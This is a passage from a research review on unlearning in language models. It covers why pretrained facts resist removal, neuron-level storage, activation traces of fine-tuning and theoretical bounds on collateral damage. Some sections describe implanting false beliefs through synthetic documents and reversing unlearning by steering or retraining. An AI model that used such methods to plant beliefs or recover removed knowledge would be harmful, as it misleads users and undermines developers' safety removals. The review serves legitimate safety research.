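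where $s$ is the sharpness, so the same change does more harm in a sharper model. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lowering the rate raises this ceiling. Evidence that large language models behave in the same way is so far only suggestive, because they use more complicated training algorithms.

The learning rate in fine-tuning also affects how much general ability a model loses. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at several rates and compared them once they fitted the new data equally well. Those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original. This is another reason for caution about unlearning studies that use a single learning rate for every fact.

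Learning-rate decay probably does not fully explain progressive sensitivity. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, every model finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were still more sensitive. However, a longer schedule includes more steps at low learning rates, which could matter.

This work is about damage to a model as a whole. It cannot explain why one fact in a model is harder to remove than another, because pretrained and fine-tuned facts in the same model share the same sharpness. It does suggest that an unlearning update of a given size will do more collateral damage in a heavily trained model. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models. Springer and colleagues saw no loss of final performance in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B's final performance began to fall at roughly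 2,500. Llama 3 8B, which Deeb and Roger used, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

So extra pretraining does not make everything a model knows harder to remove. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, early exposure protects a subject because the model is trained on that subject during pretraining, and the runs are the same length in every comparison.

### A trace of when the model learned something

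Models also seem to retain rough information about how recently they trained on a subject. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another, for five epochs each. The datasets contained questions and answers about historical figures, with every name replaced by a random string so that the model could not draw on pretraining. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on new questions about these strings.

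The average activations for the six datasets, when projected onto a suitable plane, lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell whether a string came from the first or the last dataset with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, on strings that were not in the probe's training data. Its accuracy was lower for neighbouring datasets, especially the older ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA, where accuracy was about 85%.

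Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that training again on one of the earlier datasets moved that dataset to the most recent end of the line, so the signal does not mark the first encounter. Training on a dataset for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it toward that end, so the amount of training affects the signal too. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence explained little of the signal.

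The signal of the original training order persisted even after the researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six datasets shuffled together. Nothing in this extra training rewarded distinguishing the datasets. Probe accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. Recency alone cannot explain this, because by then the model had seen every dataset equally recently.

An unlearning method could use such a signal to sort its targets by how recently the model appears to have learned them. For example, a developer who has lost the records of a fine-tuning run could identify the subjects that appear recent. Sorting might be useful if recent facts respond better to standard methods, as the birthdays did under gradient difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to report which of two training stages a string came from. It was right about 80% of the time on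 strings not used in that fine-tuning, so the model's own computations can also use this information.

The signal describes activations, so it would not show the developer which weights to change. Erasing the direction that carries it would obscure when the model learned about a person, but would not remove any facts about that person from the model. The signal would also be of little help with a request to delete one fact about a person about whom the model has learned much else. The researchers tested this case by putting every person in both stages and varying only the questions. Probes could identify the stage of a particular question just 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that ability.

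The line is even more doubtful as a tool for pretrained knowledge. All the experiments used fine-tuning, on models of at most eight billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the line already exists in the pretrained model, because it pointed in nearly the same direction in separate runs with different data, but they did not test whether it orders facts from pretraining. A fact that appears throughout the corpus also has no single date to recover.

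Unlearning may move its target towards the recent end of the line, because gradient ascent and NPO both train on text about the target, and training on a subject moved it in that direction. If so, someone with access to the weights could find out what the developer had tried to remove by looking for subjects that seem recent but about which the model gives little information.

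## Evidence from inside the model on where facts are stored

Pretrained facts might survive unlearning because the model stores each one in several places and the removal method reaches only some of them. This explanation, redundancy, is plausible because thousands of documents may state a well-known fact in different words, and training on them may leave separate copies in the weights. A fact that fine-tuning repeats five times in the same words would probably have fewer copies. Researchers have found signs that models store pretrained facts in more than one place, but the evidence is disputed, and a fact stored in only one place can also survive unlearning.

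### Sets of neurons that can each produce a fact

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors to the model's running representation of a token. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a layer in terms equivalent to

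$$x^{\ell+1} = x^\ell + A^\ell + M^\ell, \qquad M^\ell = \sum_i m_i^\ell v_i^\ell,$$

where $x^\ell$ is the representation entering layer $\ell$, $A^\ell$ is the output of attention and $M^\ell$ is the output of the MLP. Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. Its coefficient $m_i^\ell$ depends on the input, while its value vector $v_i^\ell$ is part of the weights. On a common view, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which of them the model uses.

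Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave a model an incomplete sentence, such as "The capital of Tanzania is", and calculated how the probability $F$ of the right answer depends on each neuron's activation. A neuron's attribution score is

$$\text{Attr} = (\bar{w} - w') \int_0^1 F'\big(w' + \alpha(\bar{w} - w')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

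where $\bar{w}$ is its normal activation and $w'$ is a baseline, its activation when an uninformative marker replaces a word of the sentence. For a single neuron the expression works out to $F(\bar{w}) - F(w')$, the change in the answer's probability between the two activations. Neurons that score above a threshold are called knowledge neurons, a term from earlier work by Damai Dai and colleagues. On this definition a neuron with a perfect backup would score close to zero, so the method may overlook some of the redundancy it could help to find.

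Chen and colleagues then silenced the knowledge neurons one at a time, selected those that had little effect on their own, and silenced these in pairs. If silencing a pair greatly reduced the answer's probability, they concluded that both neurons stored the fact and that the model needed at least one of them. They tested only pairs because the number of possible subsets doubles with every additional neuron. Such pairs also appeared in models trained on a single language, so the copies are not simply one per language.

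They call these neurons "degenerate", a term from biology, to distinguish them from redundant parts that a developer could delete without harming the model. Each neuron in a pair may also help to store other facts. If so, storing a fact in several places would make it both harder to remove and more entangled with other facts, because removing every copy would damage several of them.

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), the same group, Chen, Cao and colleagues, allowed for larger sets and grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them. They treated strongly connected neurons as close together, gradually raised the distance at which two neurons counted as neighbours, and looked for groups that stayed the same over a wide range of distances. They kept those that could produce the answer on their own. The table shows how far the answer's probability fell, as a share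 of its original value, when they silenced these sets in GPT-2.

| Number of sets for the fact | Average drop after silencing some sets | Drop after silencing all sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |
| Average over all results | 9.3% | 55.6% |

If two sets held different parts of a fact, silencing both should have lowered the answer's probability by about twice as much as silencing one, or roughly 16%. The actual drop was 53%, which suggests that each set can substitute for the other. The drop after silencing one set is small partly because the method keeps only sets that are enough on their own, but this selection does not guarantee the large drop after silencing them all. Even with all the sets silenced, the answer kept over 40% of its original probability on average, so these sets do not contain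 all the information the model stores about a fact.

The pairs from the 2023 method did badly on this test. Silencing one neuron in a pair raised the answer's probability by 0.8%, and silencing both lowered it by only 0.9%. The evidence for redundancy therefore comes mainly from the larger sets.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on updated facts, such as a new dominant variant of Covid-19. The neurons with the largest changes overlapped more with the degenerate sets than with knowledge neurons in general. Fine-tuning may therefore write new facts partly into the neurons that already hold pretrained ones, which would be evidence against any theory that the two kinds of knowledge are stored in separate places. The researchers did not check whether the new facts also had backups.

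### Storage or routing

An attribution score measures how much a neuron influences an answer, but a neuron can influence an answer without storing anything. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined this possibility by applying Dai and colleagues' method to the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts, and eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the lists. If neurons stored particular facts, the lists for prompts about different subjects, such as Paris and Jupiter, should have overlapped less.

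Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell noticeably for only one. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing the model towards common words such as "the" and "and". Without them, the answer that attention has already supplied comes through more strongly. In a small further test, Balogh copied the neurons' activations from a question about one country's capital to a question about another's. The model's answer did not switch to the first country's capital in any of five cases. On this account, the neurons route information by controlling how much a signal from elsewhere affects the output.

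Balogh's finding covers only the last layer of one small model, which may be unusual because the model has nearly finished its prediction by then. Balogh cites earlier work in which MLPs in the middle layers do promote the right answer. Chen and colleagues studied sets of neurons that back each other up. These sets span several layers by construction, and silencing them lowered the answer's probability. Balogh tested ordinary knowledge neurons and did not look for such sets.

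The criticism still exposes a gap in the evidence for redundancy. If silencing a set makes the answer disappear, the model needs that set, but the set may only pass on a fact stored elsewhere. The apparent copies could therefore be several routes to one copy. Unlearning that closed every route would then suppress the fact without removing it.

### How much redundancy could explain

Even if these copies exist, redundancy explains slow suppression better than it explains recovery. If any one copy is enough to produce an answer, the model will keep giving that answer until every copy is destroyed. This could be why Chew and colleagues' models took longer to stop recognising real landmarks than invented ones.

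In Deeb and Roger's experiments, by contrast, the model stopped giving the pretrained answers, then gave them again after further training on other facts. Since the answers stopped, the unlearning method must have blocked every copy of those facts that it did not destroy. Extra copies make it more likely that at least one escapes destruction, but a fact with a single copy would also return if the method had only blocked it.

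None of the researchers cited here on model internals, including Chen and colleagues, compared redundancy for the same fact learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning, so it remains a hypothesis that pretrained facts have more copies. Researchers could test this with the *Hubble* models by counting the sets of neurons that can produce each inserted fact, in a model pretrained on it and in one fine-tuned on it, before and after unlearning. They would also need to check that these sets store the facts rather than just route them.

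### Birthdays taught to one half of a model and unlearned in the other

To check the retraining test, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned them in the second half. The first half stayed frozen during unlearning, so the weights that had learned the birthdays did not change, regardless of how the model answered. This shows that a fine-tuned fact can survive unlearning without being stored redundantly, if the removal method acts on different layers from the ones that learned it.

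Unlearning under these conditions was difficult. The researchers searched extensively for suitable settings, needed several attempts with the final ones, and applied the loss only to the digits of the year. Retraining worked quickly and without repeated attempts, raising accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 35% to 83%. Accuracy was similar, at 82%, on the birthdays the method had tried to keep, so the remaining shortfall from the original 98% may be general damage to recall.

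In the main experiment, where gradient difference could change every layer, the model did not recover most of the birthdays. Both experiments used the same kind of fact, learned by fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone does not make a fact easy to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the main experiment used exam questions as the retain set.

A mismatch between where a fact is stored and where the unlearning method changes the model may therefore explain part of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. Unlearning normally happens soon after fine-tuning and uses similar text, so it may change many of the same weights that fine-tuning changed to store the fact. Pretraining stores facts over a much longer series of updates, and a short unlearning run may mostly change other weights. The experiment shows that a mismatch can preserve a fact, but Deeb and Roger did not locate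 their pretrained facts, so it is unknown whether this happened in the main comparison.

### Where unlearning changes a model

Hong and colleagues looked for the changes behind apparently successful unlearning of pretrained knowledge. They chose ten well-known concepts for each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and trained the models to unlearn them using gradient difference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. The training texts came from OLMo's pretraining corpus and from a public replication of LLaMA's.

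They then restored one part of the original model at a time, in five neighbouring layers. In some runs they put back the value vectors. In others they put back the coefficients or the attention outputs that the original model had computed for the same question. They measured the effect with a knowledge recovery score:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference from the original model after restoration}}{\text{difference from the original model before restoration}}.$$

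The difference is the mean squared error in the model's scores for possible next tokens, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. A KRS of 0 means restoration did not help, and 1 means it fully restored the original output.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with a KRS below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention outputs in later layers raised the KRS above 0.4. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the facts in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves them.

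These restorations are not quite comparable. Coefficients from the original model reflect everything that model computed in earlier layers, possibly including the answer itself, so restoring them near the output will almost certainly help, no matter where unlearning changed the weights. Restored value vectors are still combined with the unlearned model's coefficients, so they might not help even if unlearning had damaged them. The best evidence that the unlearned model's late value vectors still work is that they produced nearly the original output when combined with the original coefficients. This does not rule out damage to value vectors in earlier layers, where much of a fact may be stored.

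Changes near the output could also explain side effects. In a second experiment with four unlearning methods, the further answers about the target drifted from the original, the further answers to unrelated questions did too. We would expect this if unlearning adjusts late stages of processing that many subjects share.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a similar pattern for fine-tuned knowledge. They translated TOFU's questions about invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on them, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about two of the 200 authors. Their main method was DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. They compared the model's activations for each question before and after unlearning. In Qwen, the activations pointed in almost the same direction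 through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones.

The change was also largely reversible without further training. Xiang and colleagues made a separate copy of the fine-tuned model unlearn different authors, and calculated the average change $g$ in its activations. They then subtracted this direction from the activations $h$ of the original unlearned model as it answered:

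$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, g.$$

Here $g$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers calculated the direction without using the target authors, yet it recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions recovered much less. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tuned $\alpha$ on the target questions. The same pattern appeared with gradient ascent and NPO, so it was not specific to training on refusals.

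Some of the change appeared in earlier layers. A second analysis, which projected the activations onto their two main directions of variation, separated the fine-tuned and unlearned models by layer 10 for Chinese questions. The unlearned model's activations also stayed far from those of the model that had never learned about the authors. Activations can point in similar directions and still differ in small ways that matter, so we can't conclude that unlearning left the earlier layers untouched.

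The recovery conflicts with the simple rule that unlearning removes fine-tuned facts and only hides pretrained ones. Gradient difference removed most of the birthdays Deeb and Roger had taught their model, but even gradient ascent did not remove most of what Xiang and colleagues' model had learned about authors. The size of the task may partly explain the difference. Deeb and Roger targeted all the birthdays in their main experiment, so the method could undo everything the model had learned in that fine-tuning run. Xiang and colleagues targeted 1% of the authors and trained the model to keep its knowledge of the other 99%, which may have favoured a small change that blocks a few answers.

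### The wrapper account of fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an existing capability. This older account explains why unlearning by fine-tuning tends to leave pretrained knowledge in place.

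They define a capability as a function $f$ whose result a simple linear readout can recover from some layer of the model, even if the model does not output it. Fine-tuning then produces $g \circ f$, where $g$ is the wrapper. If someone removes $g$ or trains the model to forget it, $f$ becomes visible again.

Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one task, they started with a small transformer that counts how often one letter appears in a string, and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the second letter always appeared $q$ more times than the first, where $q$ is a fixed number. A model can then answer correctly by counting the old letter and adding $q$, without learning to count the new one. They built some of these transformers by compiling a program directly into the weights and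 trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar.

After fine-tuning, removing a few weights or neurons often made the model perform its old task again. A linear probe could still read out the old answer. Further training on a small amount of the pretraining data also quickly revived the old capability. Results were similar for a model trained on simple children's stories.

Jain and colleagues' account suggests that an unlearning method adds a wrapper that withholds certain answers, and that retraining on a few of those answers removes it. This matches the recovery of pretrained facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments and the changes in late layers that Hong and colleagues report. However, Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning at learning rates often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining, so their conclusions may not hold for more aggressive unlearning.

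The wrapper account is less convincing as an explanation of why fine-tuned birthdays are easy to remove, although Deeb and Roger cite it for that purpose. A wrapper modifies a capability the model already has, and no existing capability contains the birth year of an invented person. Fine-tuning may use the model's existing way of retrieving birth years, but it has to add the years themselves somewhere.

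### Implanted facts that resemble genuine knowledge

Fine-tuning does not always produce shallow knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how far the model treated them as true. For each fact, they had another model write about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned with LoRA, using the same next-token objective as pretraining.

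The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance. Slocum and colleagues looked at three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Use.** The model had to apply the fact in tasks that did not mention it. After learning that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, for example, it wrote code for a smart oven and estimated a bakery's maintenance costs.
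- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Probes trained to separate true from false statements classified the model's activations for statements of the implanted fact and of the original one.

Most of the implanted facts passed most of these tests. The model used them in indirectly related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. The probes tended to classify them as true and the original facts as false. Facts that contradicted basic world knowledge were more fragile. The model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. AlphaEdit, the editing method Li and colleagues also tested, did poorly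 throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

Slocum and colleagues found more differences with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in an eight-billion-parameter model and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false facts, but failed on all the facts dated after the model's training data ended and on three of the five plausible false facts about earlier events. The probes may also detect something other than falsehood, since the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text.

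Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, read activations in a different way, by translating them into the words they make more likely. In Qwen3-8B, words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared in these translations when a model discussed its own implanted fact, but they did appear for false facts it had not learned. Training a model on a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, though its scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

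When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the fact generalised less well. This suggests that the shallowness of many fine-tuned facts depends at least partly on how researchers teach them, not just on the training stage.

Slocum and colleagues did not try to unlearn the facts they implanted, so their results don't show that a deeply implanted fact is hard to remove. A fact taught with LoRA can pass tests of belief and still be removed completely if the developer has kept the added matrices separate and deletes them. A useful experiment would be to apply gradient difference to facts taught through varied documents, without deleting any matrices, and see whether the facts return after retraining. If they did, Deeb and Roger's result for birthdays would be due more to repetitive training text than to fine-tuning itself.

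### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on one subject can change its activations even on unrelated text, including when the model treats the implanted fact as true. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens.

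The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated this difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar to that data, even in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent that had these words and texts and could ask each model five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the words or texts identified it in 39%.

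Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Because every training document concerns the same subject, a slight, constant bias toward that subject can improve the model's predictions of them. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two. Unlike the recency signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, the trace reveals the subject of the training and appears even on unrelated text.

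Mixing other material into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding one web document for every ten about the false fact reduced it substantially, and adding two for every one about the fact almost eliminated the effect on generated text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the smallest amount of added material, but the model also learned the false fact less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B. Broad fine-tuning for conversation left little or no detectable trace.

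Most unlearning benchmarks use narrow fine-tuning of this kind. TOFU's questions all concern invented authors, and Deeb and Roger's birthday data has even less variety. A model trained on such data may acquire a shared shift towards the subject as well as the individual facts, and an unlearning method could lower the model's score by reversing that shift. This may partly explain why unlearning one invented author damaged answers about the others in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test this by adding increasing amounts of web text to the birthday data, keeping the number of exposures to each birthday fixed, and checking whether more birthdays return after unlearning and retraining.

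## Mathematical accounts of why removal costs differ

Two groups have started from explicit assumptions about a model's weights and derived differences in how well knowledge survives. Chew and colleagues prove that removing pretrained knowledge must damage other knowledge, while a developer can undo fine-tuning without such damage. In their account, pretrained knowledge lasts because it is tied to all of the model's other knowledge. Feng and colleagues, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, prove that early exposure protects what a model learns in post-training from later training on other subjects. Early exposure, by contrast, helps by keeping that knowledge separate from the rest.

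### A lower bound on the damage

Chew and colleagues describe a model's knowledge with two scores that depend on its weights. The score $s_{\text{target}}$ measures knowledge of the concept to be removed, and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ measures knowledge of other concepts. Each could be, for example, the average log-probability of the correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is at most a threshold $\tau$.

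Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights. If the model learned the target during fine-tuning, the developer can restore $\theta_0$, which never contained it. The held-out score then returns to its value before fine-tuning, so the damage by this measure is zero.

If the target came from pretraining, $\theta_0$ already contains it. The target score has to fall by at least $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, and the weights have to move by some update $\delta$ to achieve this. The proof makes three assumptions about the region around $\theta_0$. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$. The held-out score is nearly as high as it can be, so its gradient $g$ at $\theta_0$ has length at most $\varepsilon_0$. Lastly, every update carries a penalty that grows with the square of its length:

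$$\text{change in } s_{\text{heldout}} \;\le\; g^\top\delta - \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

From the limit on the target score, $\gamma \le K\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the update must have length at least $\gamma/K$. The best an update of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ can do for the held-out score, before the penalty, is to raise it by $\varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$. The damage is therefore at least

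$$\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert - \varepsilon_0\right).$$

Once the bracket is positive, this expression grows with the length of the update, so the shortest permitted update gives the smallest value:

$$\text{damage} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

The bound is positive only if $\gamma > 2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, which Chew and colleagues add as a condition.

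With the invented values $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$, lowering the target score by $\gamma$ causes damage of at least $0.2\gamma^2 - 0.02\gamma$. This lower bound is 0.04 for a reduction of 0.5 and 0.18 for a reduction of 1, so doubling the reduction makes the bound 4.5 times as large. For reductions of 0.1 or less, the bound is zero or negative and so does not rule out removal without damage. A developer who accepts damage of at most 0.04 cannot lower the target score by more than 0.5.

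Such a bound does not explain why pretrained facts came back in Deeb and Roger's experiments, since most of the dates returned even after RMU had nearly ruined the model. The bound concerns what a model's answers show, so it applies to both suppression and removal. It does not predict whether a suppressed fact will return.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The result for fine-tuned knowledge depends on what the damage is measured against. For pretrained knowledge, Chew and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the model just before unlearning. For fine-tuned knowledge, they compare it with the model before fine-tuning. If they had used the model just before unlearning in both cases, the damage from restoring the old weights would be

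$$s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights. This is positive whenever fine-tuning also taught the model something worth keeping. A company that fine-tunes a model on ten thousand support documents, one of which contains a customer's address, would lose all ten thousand by going back. Free removal therefore requires a saved checkpoint and a fine-tuning run with nothing else of value in it.

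Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint in a way that keeps the later training. They fine-tune the checkpoint $\theta_c$ on the forget set to get $\theta_1$, and subtract the resulting change from the final model $\theta_D$:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_D - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_c).$$

This resembles the task vectors that Wu and colleagues tested, except that the change comes from a model not yet trained on the forget set. An optional term adds back a change computed from retained data.

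Rezaei and colleagues taught OLMo-2-7B about TOFU's 200 invented authors and then removed 20 of them. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true one, to a false one or to that of a model trained without the 20 authors. Before unlearning, the model avoided the true answer on 19% of questions about the 20 authors and gave acceptable answers on 94% of questions about the rest. Unlearning with the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning changed these figures to 84% and 82%. With a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, they were 78% and 64%. Even with the ideal checkpoint, removing some of what the model learned in fine-tuning worsened its answers about the rest.

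Developers also save checkpoints during pretraining. If a document appears only late in pretraining, there is an earlier checkpoint that was not trained on it, just as there is for a fine-tuned fact. Rezaei and colleagues added all their targets after the main pretraining run, so they did not test this case. But whether a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint seems to depend on which checkpoints were saved and what else the model has learned since. The training stage seems to matter only through its effect on these two factors.

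### Whether the bound depends on where knowledge came from

The proof for pretrained knowledge does not depend on the knowledge having come from pretraining. It also holds with the fine-tuned weights in place of $\theta_0$, provided the same three assumptions hold for those weights. A fine-tuned fact would then have the same minimum removal cost as a pretrained one.

Deleting the old checkpoint does not by itself make the assumptions true, however. Suppose fine-tuning taught the target and left the held-out score unchanged. Reversing the fine-tuning update would then remove the target without changing that score, even if the checkpoint is gone. Given the limits on $\varepsilon_0$, an update of that length that leaves the score unchanged contradicts the quadratic penalty. The two halves of the proposition therefore differ in whether they assume the target can be removed without affecting the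 held-out score. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is a strong assumption and describe the bound as conditional.

The source of the knowledge could still matter if pretraining tends to produce a larger penalty. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, show that the collateral damage can vary widely even when all the knowledge was learned in pretraining. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia text, of which about 3.7% was biology. For the final part of training, ranging from 0 to 100% of the steps depending on the model, biology articles could update only a small reserved set of weights in each layer, and the model had to predict some of the other articles with those weights switched off. The longer a model was trained this way, the further apart biology and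 other subjects lay in its activations.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods and compared how much the loss on other text had risen when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Under RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the loss on other text rose about a quarter as much for the most disentangled models as for the most entangled one. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the rise was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

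All six models learned biology in pretraining from the same articles, so removal cost can differ fourfold even when the knowledge has the same origin. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the reserved weights may also have changed the models in other ways. The experiment measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the biology knowledge would return after retraining.

History can affect unlearning in a way the bound leaves out. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, analyse two linear regression models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it is

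$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0,$$

where $X$ holds the $k$ inputs in the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. The part of the difference that lies along these inputs grows exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of the models can match a model retrained without the forget set.

Yu and colleagues also tested which training order makes unlearning harder in language models, which the theorem does not establish. They fine-tuned five models on four datasets in different orders, then tried to unlearn one of the four, a set of refusals to harmful requests. With gradient ascent and NPO, all five models forgot the refusals least when they had learned them last. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by 2.9 when they came last and by 14.9 when they came first. This counts against the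 idea that fine-tuned facts are easy to suppress because they are recent. However, refusals are a behaviour rather than a set of facts, and all four datasets came after pretraining.

### Whether every change to the weights does damage

The quadratic penalty has to apply to every small update, so the loss on held-out knowledge must curve upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction around $\theta_0$. A single flat direction makes this impossible. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the target score depends only on the first and the held-out score only on the second. Lowering the first weight removes the target without changing the held-out score, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the assumption.

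Real networks probably have many nearly flat directions. If a developer measures held-out knowledge with 10,000 answers, a model with eight billion weights must have billions of directions in which the weights can move without changing any of those answers' probabilities to first order. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) cites studies of trained networks that found a few steep directions and almost no curvature in most others.

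A very small $\mu$ makes the bound useless. If $\mu$ is 0.001 in the example above, the bound is positive only when the target score falls by more than 40. If the score is the log-probability of a one-word answer, a fall of 40 makes the answer about $10^{17}$ times less likely.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* reports what a model loses when some of these directions are removed. The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text and removed the low-curvature components of the weights in three layers of OLMo-2-7B. The model could then recite only 3.4% of a set of memorised passages, down from 99.9%. It kept at least 95% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on arithmetic. Whether a nearly flat direction is safe to change therefore depends on what the developer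 wants to keep. Curvature averaged over general text can miss a direction that matters for a few rare facts. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, one of the rarest types of fact, fell by 78%.

These results make a positive $\mu$ in all directions implausible for a large network. The proof needs only a weaker assumption, that the penalty applies to updates that lower the target score far enough. This can hold in a network with billions of flat directions, provided none of them leads to forgetting. But it amounts to assuming that the target is entangled with other knowledge, and that entanglement must be measured. Shen and colleagues suppressed single pretrained facts with little harm to others in two of three models, so the penalty for suppression can evidently be small.

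Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, put a measure of entanglement directly into a bound for models that generate images. They define $\kappa$ as the share of a concept's region in activation space that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Under their assumptions, any erasure changes the activations for other concepts by an average of at least

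$$\frac{\kappa(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the erased concept, and $L$ limits how quickly the images change with the activations. If $\kappa$ is zero, so is the minimum damage. After the strongest eraser tested was applied to "castle", which has an estimated overlap of 0.27, the model scored 32 out of 100 for generating related concepts. It scored 2 after the same eraser was applied to "dog", which has an estimated overlap of 0.89.

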